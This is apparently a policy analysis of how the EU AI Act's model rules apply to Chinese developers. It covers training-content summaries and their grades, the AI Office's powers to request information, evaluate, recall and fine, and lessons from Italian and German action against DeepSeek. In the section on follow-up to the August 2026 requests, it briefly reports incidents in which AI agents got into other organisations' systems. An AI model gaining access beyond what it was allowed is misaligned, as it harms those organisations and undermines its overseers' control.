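The uncertainty is more serious for some models than for others. If a model qualifies for the open-source exemption, the alternative route looks quite workable, because the developer has to defend only its copyright policy and can revise it if the AI Office objects. The route is much more hazardous for an open-weight model with systemic risk. If the AI Office rejects the risk assessment after release, the developer can correct its documents but can't recall the downloaded copies. Such a developer would be wise to discuss its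 plans with the AI Office before publishing the weights. The European Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance.

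## What Chinese developers have published so far

By early December 2026, MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had each published a training-content summary for at least one model. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu apparently had not. The summary is the only document that the Act requires a provider to make public, so a developer that has not published one is probably in breach. A developer that has not published a copyright policy or risk assessment may still have an adequate one on file.

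### What a training-content summary must contain

The mandatory template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is six pages long and covers these topics:

| Topic | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Names and contact details of the provider and its authorised representative; the model's version; any model it builds on; the date it reached the EU market |
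| Types and amounts of data | Whether the data includes text, images, audio or video; the amount of each, in one of three broad bands; the latest date of collection |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a general description of the rest |
| Private datasets | Whether the provider licensed data from rightsholders or got it from other third parties |
| Scraped data | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the period of collection, the kinds of websites, and the top 10% of domains (for smaller companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower) |
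| User data | Whether the provider trained on users' conversations with the model or on data from its other services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Processing | How the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images, that the developer used. A developer that trained on a hundred public text datasets of equal size could therefore leave all of them unnamed.

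The size bands reveal little about modern models. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, and Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* reports that both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, fall in that band. DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 would also fall there.

The list of domains is more useful, because a newspaper can check whether its site is on it. The section on synthetic data could be equally revealing for Chinese developers. A provider must name any model on the market that generated its training data, so a developer that trained on an American model's outputs, as the House committee alleges, would have to disclose it. But providers fill in the form themselves, and Maynard points out that nobody audits the answers.

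The European Commission expects providers to publish the summary by the day the model reaches the EU market, both on their website and wherever they distribute the model. A provider that trains the model further on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

There is no official register of summaries. The fullest record comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Its post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) came out on 7 August, five days after the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The lab had found 39 summaries and graded 38, which averaged about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It judged that another 20 models needed a summary and lacked one, not counting older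 models whose providers have until August 2027.

The grades use a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a 2026 paper by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz. The three researchers split the template into its fields and wrote 242 questions about them, such as whether the provider has given its name and whether that name identifies a specific organisation. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25, depending on how much a bad answer would matter.

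The answers produce two percentages. The transparency score covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score covers whether people can find, understand and act on it. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* page, the minimum is 95% for an A+, 90% for an A, 80% for a B+, 75% for a B, 60% for a C+, 50% for a C, 40% for a D+ and 25% for a D. Anything below 25% is an F.

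The researchers acknowledge that their choice of weights is subjective. They also assume that a provider's answers are true unless the summary contradicts itself or other evidence emerges. A provider can therefore get a good grade by filling in the form well, even if nobody has checked its claims.

"Missing" means only that the lab couldn't find a summary. Its researchers complained that summaries were very hard to find, and that some were several links deep in a company's website. By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 as missing.

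### Which Chinese models have a summary

In early August, the AI Accountability Lab could find only one public summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax's for its M3 model. MiniMax was still the only Chinese developer on the lab's *Discovered Public Summaries* page on 21 August, when the page listed 44 documents. The AI Office sent its first requests for information three days later, which may have prompted some of the other Chinese developers to publish.

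The grades below come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page as of early December:

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | M3 | C+ | C |
| MiniMax | H3 | Not yet graded | Not yet graded |
| Tencent | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 (video) | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | Seedream 5.0 Pro (images) | C | D |
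| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Alibaba | None listed | – | – |
| Moonshot AI | None listed | – | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None listed | – | – |

Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu aren't on the lab's list of missing summaries either, but the lab calls that list preliminary, so their absence doesn't show that they have complied. All three have released models since August 2025, including Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The open-source exemption doesn't cover the summary, so each of these models should have had one when it was released. Unless the companies have published summaries that the lab overlooked, they are in breach.

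#### MiniMax's summary for M3

MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is dated 22 July, about seven weeks after the model reached the EU market. It mostly follows the template. MiniMax trained M3 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours of video. The summary names the company's crawler, MINIMAX_UA, which collected data from about April to December 2025. MiniMax says the crawler obeys robots.txt and can't bypass paywalls. Website owners can use its name to block it in future.

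The answers are vague where rightsholders would most want detail. The only public dataset MiniMax names is Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, and it doesn't say which editions it used. It lists kinds of websites instead of the most-scraped domains. One kind, "document-hosting and sharing services", could include anything from a university archive to a site full of pirated books. The only models it names as sources of synthetic data are its own.

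Some of MiniMax's answers are hard to reconcile. It didn't tick audio as a type of training data, but ticked it under synthetic data. It also said it had not trained on users' conversations with the model, then wrote that it may use "user interaction data generated from our AI products". It may have meant conversations with its other models, but a user can't tell.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Minimax M3* (2026) page gave the summary a C+ for transparency (70%) and a D+ for usefulness (49%). The lab has since raised the usefulness grade to a C.

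The summary names Prighter GmbH, the firm Mätzler founded, as MiniMax's authorised representative. This is the clearest public evidence that any Chinese developer has appointed one.

MiniMax ticked "Yes" when asked whether it had signed the Code. The Commission's lists of 1 August and 9 September include neither MiniMax nor Nanonoble Pte. Ltd., the company named in the summary as the provider. MiniMax could have signed and asked the Commission not to publish its name, but a mistake seems more likely, because it would make little sense to hide a signature and then announce it in a public document. The lab still gave this section of the summary 98% for transparency, so a high grade from the lab is weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

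#### DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance

DeepSeek (2026) published technical documentation for V4 on 27 April, three days after releasing the model. The document describes V4's architecture, size, licence and intended uses. Its headings closely match those of the Code's Model Documentation Form, so DeepSeek seems to have borrowed the format without signing the Code.

The document gives much less detail about training data. DeepSeek writes that it used public information from the internet and licensed third-party data for pre-training, and that a small part of the data for later training may draw on user input. It names no dataset, crawler or website. The lab has since graded a DeepSeek summary, presumably a later document, since this one doesn't use the Commission's template and the lab found no DeepSeek summary in August. The summary it graded received the lowest transparency grade of any Chinese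 model's.

Tencent's summary for Hy3 received the same grades as MiniMax's. ByteDance has published the most summaries of the seven companies, covering text, image and video models. Its record on open models is weaker. The European Open Source AI Index found the weights of ByteDance's Seed-OSS model but no information about the sources of its training data.

### Copyright, model documentation and safety

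None of the seven developers appears to have published a separate copyright policy for the EU, but they may still have one, because the policy doesn't have to be public. MiniMax's summary describes some of what such a policy would contain, and Tencent's and ByteDance's summaries should too, because the template has a section on opt-outs. In its V4 documentation, DeepSeek makes a general promise to comply with intellectual property law but doesn't explain how its crawlers recognise an opt-out.

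There is also no obvious contact for European copyright complaints. MiniMax's summary names the provider and its representative but gives no address for either, although the template requires contact details. Signatories to the Code commit to providing a dedicated complaints contact. The Act does not expressly require one, but a non-signatory would have to explain how rightsholders can reach it.

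**Model documentation.** Chinese developers publish a lot about how their open models work, including the parameter and token counts used to estimate training computation. Tencent has also published some results from internal tests of Hy3, including how often the model makes things up.

The developers are less open about data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford-led study, assessed Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The average score across all companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and training data was one of the weakest areas. The Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek-R1 zero for disclosing how the company acquired its data. DeepSeek had said the underlying model was trained on "plain web pages and e-books", but had not said how it obtained the books.

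According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit their own reports to the index, so the researchers compiled them from public information. They did the same for Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

There is no clear sign that any of the seven has published a safety framework or a systemic-risk evaluation of the kind the Code describes. By signing the Seoul commitments, Zhipu and MiniMax promised to publish a framework. Not doing so would break that promise but would not breach the Act. Companies may have tested their models without publishing the results, and even signatories send their Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence.

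The best public evidence about a Chinese model's dangerous capabilities may come from the US standards agency NIST, which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of hacking challenges. The model scored 32%, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek could cite this result to argue that V4 Pro is less capable than the leading models. But the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, and a test that someone else ran for other purposes wouldn't meet that requirement.

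### How the signatories compare

Many signatories also published late. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, for releasing new models with only a brief description of the training data. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they still couldn't find a proper summary from any leading developer. Of the five summaries they graded, mostly from small open-source teams, only Microsoft's failed.

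Most of the large developers published their summaries shortly before or after enforcement began, and these have much the same faults as MiniMax's. In August, the lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it scraped. Mistral hadn't named its crawler, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, without saying whether it did. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still listed as missing one in December.

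| Developer | Signed the Code? | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Yes | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | No | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Amazon | Yes | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Yes | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Tencent | No | Hy3 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Yes | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| ByteDance | No | Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
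| DeepSeek | No | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Yes | Phi-4 | D | F |

Whether a developer signed the Code predicts little about these grades. Tencent did better than Anthropic on both measures, and DeepSeek did better than Microsoft's Phi-4. The best summaries came mainly from developers that promote their openness, including Pleias, which signed, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which did not.

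All 46 models on the December list of missing summaries belong to signatories, including 14 from Google and six from Anthropic. Signatories include most of the large Western developers, which release many models, and the lab seems to have checked their products more thoroughly, so the list does not show that signatories comply less than others. If the lab had checked Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu as thoroughly, some of their models would presumably be on the list too.

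### Chinese documents that could serve as evidence

Chinese developers already produce documents for researchers, customers and their own government. Some would be useful in a submission to the AI Office.

| Document or practice | EU duty it could help with | What it wouldn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Technical documentation; estimate of training computation | Detailed data sources, energy use |
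| Model card | Information for downstream providers | Questions that the card doesn't answer |
| Data records for Chinese regulators | Training-content summary; copyright policy | The EU template; some forms of opt-out |
| Chinese complaints channel | Handling copyright complaints | European rightsholders, if they can't find or use it |
| Chinese content-safety tests | Part of model evaluation | Most systemic risks |
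| Safety framework based on Chinese guidance | Risk assessment and mitigation | Tests of the particular model; reports to the AI Office |

Technical reports are the easiest to reuse. DeepSeek's model card for V4 omits the number of training tokens, but its technical report includes it. According to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026), DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 3% below the systemic-risk threshold before counting any further training. The AI Office could calculate this without asking DeepSeek, but it would still need to ask about the compute used in any further training.

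#### Filings under China's generative-AI rules

Companies that offer influential AI services to the Chinese public must register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* describes the register as a public list that includes tools from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. An entry shows that a company went through the process, but the AI Office would learn little about the model from it.

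The records behind the entry would be more valuable. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out safety requirements that support these filings. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, so they are almost certainly familiar with it.

Several of its requirements resemble the EU's rules on copyright and training data. A company must keep records of the data it collects and must not scrape pages that robots.txt or other technical means disallow. It needs contracts for commercial datasets and should keep records of users' consent to training on their input. It must also have an intellectual property strategy, a person in charge of that strategy and a channel for complaints. A developer that meets these requirements has much of what it needs for an EU copyright policy, but it would still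 have to check that its crawlers recognise the other machine-readable opt-outs that EU law protects.

The standard's safety tests are less useful for showing EU compliance. The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content, and at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of them. The tests mainly cover the content a model gives users, including content that is illegal in China. A developer could cite them as evidence that it tests its models systematically, but a model could pass them and still be able to help someone carry out a major cyberattack. The standard's checks for backdoors and software vulnerabilities are closer to the EU's cybersecurity duty, though they don't show that a developer protects its weights from theft.

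China has also published broader guidance. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the internet regulator released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, extending it to AI agents and open-source models. A developer could use the framework to organise its risk assessment, but citing it wouldn't be enough, because the AI Office needs to know what the developer found when it tested a particular model and why it considered the remaining risk acceptable.

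It is also uncertain how closely companies follow the Chinese standard. Its English translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question whether the stricter requirements are enforceable given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how quickly they update their models. The AI Office would need to see the records themselves, not just a certificate or registration number.

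Those records could be particularly useful for compiling the list of most-scraped domains that the EU requires. The Chinese standard requires companies to sample each data source before and after collection, and to reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Under the standard, a source can be, for example, a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset. A developer that follows the standard should therefore already know which websites it scraped. MiniMax helped draft the standard, so it would struggle to argue that it can't provide the list.

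## How the AI Office can act against a developer outside the Code

The AI Office can demand a developer's documents, test its model, order it to change or withdraw the model, and fine it, whether or not the developer has signed the Code. By early December 2026, it was publicly known to have used only the first of these powers, by sending requests for information, and the only confirmed recipients were OpenAI and Anthropic. A fine would be hard to collect from a Chinese lab with no assets in Europe, so the AI Office's best leverage is probably the company's access to European users and customers.

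A national regulator worried about Qwen can't open its own case under these rules, but Article 88 lets it ask the Commission to intervene.

| Step | When the AI Office can use it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue | At any time | Cooperate as necessary |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Reply correctly and completely by the deadline |
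| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | Give access to the model |
| Measures (Article 93) | When they are necessary and appropriate | Fix the breach, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach | Pay, or go to the Court of Justice |

The AI Office doesn't have to take these steps in order. It could fine a developer for a missing training-content summary without testing the model.

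### Talks and requests for information

The European Commission says its informal talks with providers will continue and probably intensify now that it has formal powers, which it may use when talks aren't enough. A developer can't be fined just for giving an unhelpful answer in an informal call. But ignoring informal questions was one of the things that led to a formal request in August 2026.

A formal request can cover the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer's lawyers or authorised representative can reply, but the developer is still responsible if a lawyer's answer is wrong or incomplete.

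It is less clear what happens to a developer that doesn't reply. Mätzler reports that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company may legally ignore a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. Article 91 has no "simple request" category. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine.

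Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a more lenient practice, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and the developer risks a fine only if it ignores both. A developer that ignored the first request would be relying on the Commission's leniency, because the wording of the Act gives it little protection.

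### Testing the model

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents it received aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies. It can also do so to investigate the risks of a model with systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

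The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure and took effect on 10 August, allows access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators tried.

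The developer can object to an expert it considers biased. The Commission must check whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with any provider, or has had a contract with one in the past 12 months. Experts must also keep trade secrets confidential.

Open-weight developers have less power to obstruct an evaluation. If DeepSeek refused to cooperate, the AI Office could download V4 and test it anyway, much as NIST did. It would still need DeepSeek's help to see the training data, the internal test results or the safeguards on the company's own servers. For a closed model such as Qwen3-Max, the Office could test the public API but would depend on Alibaba for any further access.

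Chinese law could make it harder for the AI Office to get information from a developer. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. Whether the AI Office counts as such a body is debatable, but a cautious developer might ask for approval first and miss the AI Office's deadline while it waits. The Act does not excuse a provider whose home government refuses approval, though the Commission can extend a deadline if the developer makes a reasoned request before it expires.

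### Ordering changes, a restriction or a recall

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as publishing a training-content summary or appointing a representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

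The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The only condition for the last measure is the general one that it be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore, in theory, withdraw a model over missing paperwork, but it would have trouble defending this in court as proportionate if a fine or an order to publish the document would be enough.

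Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Such a settlement could suit a Chinese developer because it would avoid a formal finding that the developer broke the law.

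The recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, an authority must normally hear the company before making a decision, giving it at least ten working days to respond. The authority must also give reasons for its decision and explain how to challenge it.

The July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. This could matter most for open-weight models, because stopping a release is far more effective than recalling one. A developer might challenge this power, because the articles of the Act that the regulation cites as its basis deal with arrangements for evaluations and fines and don't mention interim measures.

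### How large a fine could be

Article 101 allows fines on a developer that intentionally or negligently does any of four things: breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is the same for all four in the European Commission's consolidated text. Christoph mistakenly writes that refusing information or access carries a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

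The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to any company with turnover below €500 million.

MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, is well below that point. Its prospectus reports revenue of about $53 million for the first nine months of 2025. Even if full-year revenue were $100 million, 3% would be only $3 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. That is roughly a third of its revenue for those nine months, a serious sum for a company still making large losses.

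Alibaba reported revenue of about 996 billion yuan for the year to March 2025, or roughly €125 billion at eight yuan to the euro. Based on that revenue, its maximum fine would be about €3.7 billion. The Commission would use revenue from the financial year before its decision, so the maximum today would be different but similar in size.

These fines are maximums. The Commission must set a proportionate fine based on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so Alibaba should not be fined billions for publishing a training-content summary late.

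It is also uncertain whose turnover counts. Article 101 refers to the provider's, and MiniMax's summary for M3 names a separate company, Nanonoble, as the provider. This makes no difference for MiniMax, but a large group could name a subsidiary as the provider and argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. EU competition law usually uses the whole corporate group's turnover, and the Commission would probably do the same here, though Article 101 doesn't say so explicitly.

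Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The July regulation limits the reply to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes, and requires it to be in an official EU language. A Chinese developer would have to translate its supporting documents and sign everything with an electronic signature that meets EU standards.

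The developer can then see the Commission's file, but generally only its outside lawyers and experts can read the unredacted version. If the Commission fines it, the developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, such as a missing summary, the five years start only when the breach ends. Each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. If a developer published an overdue summary on 1 December 2026, the Commission could fine it until December 2031, and a request sent in 2030 would extend that deadline to 2035. The latest possible deadline would be December 2036, not counting time spent in court.

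### Extra powers over a developer's own chatbot

The AI Office has a second set of powers when the same company makes both the model and the product, as with DeepSeek's chatbot. These powers come from Articles 75a to 75d, which the Digital Omnibus added in July 2026, and concern the Act's rules for AI systems, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including systems used in law enforcement and certain high-risk systems.

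The AI Office can inspect the company's premises, copy its records and question its staff, but only at premises in the EU, so it cannot do this at an office in Hangzhou.

It can also impose daily penalties. Under Article 75c, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company that refuses to submit to an investigation or correct a breach can face payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. The maximum would be about €17 million a day for Alibaba and, on the 2025 figures, about $10,000 a day for MiniMax. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it doesn't clearly empower the Commission to impose them for breaches of the model rules.

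The procedure for these cases isn't final. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission published draft rules on 12 October, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt them by the end of the year. Like the July regulation, the draft allows the five-year time limit for fines to restart, up to a maximum of ten years.

### The first requests, August 2026

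The AI Office sent its first formal requests, which fell into two sets, on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them to Euractiv two days later.

The first went to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models from theft by people or by an AI, and how they secure their buildings and hardware. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen said that not every provider received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

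The second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training-content summary or hadn't answered the Commission's informal questions.

Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, and there is no public evidence that any of them is Chinese. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a request, and none replied immediately. MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* describes the recipients only as AI companies "worldwide".

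Still, they probably include at least one Chinese company. MiniMax was the only major Chinese developer known to have published a summary by then, so Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and ByteDance all seemed to meet the Commission's criterion.

Another slight hint is that Mätzler, whose firm represents MiniMax, describes the requests from a representative's position. But the firm may have other clients that received a request, and MiniMax had already published its summary.

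#### What has happened since

The known follow-up concerns American companies. On 14 October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about incidents in which their AI agents got into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those in the first set of August requests, so the requests Euronews reported may be the same letters. Legal experts disagree on whether the Act covers the incidents at all.

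In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. In an open letter also described in the newsletter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell call on the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and market removal where necessary.

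By early December 2026, no fine, compulsory evaluation or restriction on any provider's model had been reported, which is not surprising after four months. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X that December, and the first fine, €120 million against X, came two years later. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's model rules would come in late 2028.

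### What limits enforcement

Before the powers began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in July. A report by the Swiss group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

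The forty people at the AI Office can read 30 replies about copyright, but they would struggle to run in-depth evaluations of several frontier models at once, especially while also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office can hire outside experts, but Christoph notes that few people are both qualified to do this work and independent of the companies. Chinese models probably aren't the Office's first priority, because the incidents that alarmed Brussels in 2026 involved American models and small open-weight developers have fewer duties to check.

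The AI Office also depends heavily on what developers tell it. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (quoted in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, "EU AI regulation enters the 'substantive enforcement' phase", in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, but a lab in China without regular contact with the AI Office would be easier to miss.

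The Act applies to developers wherever they are based, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes, but the Commission may be unable to collect a fine from a Chinese developer. Courts in the member states enforce Commission fines, but Chinese courts have no obligation to do so. If a lab has no bank account or subsidiary in Europe, and no customers there who owe it money, there may be nothing to seize.

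The authorised representative doesn't solve this, because although the AI Office can send it a request, Article 101 provides for fines on providers, not on their representatives. Even an unpaid fine would do the lab some damage. It would be public, could deter customers, and would remain enforceable for at least five years after it became final, which might matter if the lab later wanted to open a European office.

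A developer can't delete copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded. It often can't withdraw their permission to use them either, because the Apache 2.0 licence describes its copyright grant as "irrevocable". Other users can also upload new copies under the same licence. An order to recall Hy3 would stop Tencent from distributing it but leave most existing copies running.

Nobody would know where all the copies of the model are, either. The House Committee on Homeland Security found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. There is no obvious reason Europe would be different. The committee compares this to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks. A model is much easier to replace than network equipment, but only if its user knows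 about the order and wants to comply.

### Where the EU has leverage

The large groups are as exposed to enforcement as any other company with European subsidiaries, staff and revenue. Neither ByteDance nor Alibaba could plausibly leave the European market to protect a language model. In May 2025, Ireland's data-protection authority fined TikTok, which ByteDance then owned, €530 million over transfers of Europeans' data to China. In June, Alibaba's shopping platform AliExpress gave the Commission binding commitments under the DSA.

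For a lab with no European presence, the pressure has to go through others:

- **App stores.** Apple and Google can remove a chatbot from their stores. Article 93 only covers the model's provider, so the AI Office can't use it to give them orders. But the DSA requires them to deal with notices about illegal content, and the Commission supervises both stores under that law.
- **Cloud hosts and repositories.** A company such as Hugging Face can take down weights or stop hosting a model. This prevents easy new downloads but doesn't affect private copies.
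- **Customers.** A bank or manufacturer is unlikely to build a product on a model that the Commission has restricted. The developer may lose the contract long before any fine.

The leverage over customers is probably the most useful, because Chinese developers increasingly want to sell to businesses. It is weakest against a lab that gives its models away and doesn't need European income.

### What pressure on DeepSeek achieved in 2025

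Data-protection authorities have already tried to enforce the GDPR against a Chinese AI developer with no European office, and they met the same practical problems the AI Office would face under the AI Act.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data the chatbot collected and whether DeepSeek stored it in China or used it for training. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered the two companies behind the chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data.

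The Italian action was fast, and new users could no longer get the app in the usual way. But the app disappeared before the order, so the order can't have caused this, though the Garante's questions may have. Removing an app doesn't delete it from phones that already have it, and the case didn't cover DeepSeek's open weights. Most importantly, the Garante didn't get the answers it had asked for.

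On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its data transfers to China lawful, stop them, or remove its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The two companies had to review the notice but didn't have to agree with it, so the decision on whether to remove the app was theirs.

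The Garante opened an investigation along with its order, but it is unclear whether the investigation has ended or whether the order still applies. It is also unclear whether Apple or Google removed the app in Germany because of Kamp's notice.

Regulators had more success with DeepSeek in a third case. Italy's competition authority, which also handles consumer protection, opened an investigation in June 2025 because DeepSeek didn't warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. DeepSeek negotiated, and by January 2026 the authority had closed the case in return for binding commitments to improve the warnings. Improving them required little work, whereas ending data transfers to China could have meant rebuilding the service. If DeepSeek treats the AI Office the same way, it will probably supply a better training-content summary when asked, but resist handing over its source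 code.

DeepSeek also seems less dismissive of European law than it was in January 2025, since its April 2026 documentation for V4 appears to copy the format of the Code's form.

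## Using Chinese models in Europe: chatbots, cloud hosts and products built on them

European companies may use a model whose developer hasn't signed the Code. The developer remains responsible for the model, and a company that builds a product on it is responsible for that product. The company's main practical problem is getting enough information about the model. If the developer has documented it badly, the company has to find that information itself.

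### How much Europeans use Chinese models, and why

There are no representative figures on European companies' use of Chinese models, according to *Chinese AI Models Are Changing the Economics of AI in ERP*, an article in the business-software publication ERP Today. Many of the known cases are trials, and larger companies usually run Chinese models alongside American and European ones. Actual use is probably higher than the public cases suggest, because a company can download open weights without signing a contract with the developer or telling anyone.

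Siemens told Reuters in June 2026 that it uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen along with American and European models (Marchandon, *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*). Siemens also has a partnership with Alibaba. It says in its press release only that the two companies are exploring how Qwen could support its product-management software, which is more tentative than Huxiu's commentary suggests. The more concrete part of the deal, a cloud service for engineering simulations, is for customers in China.

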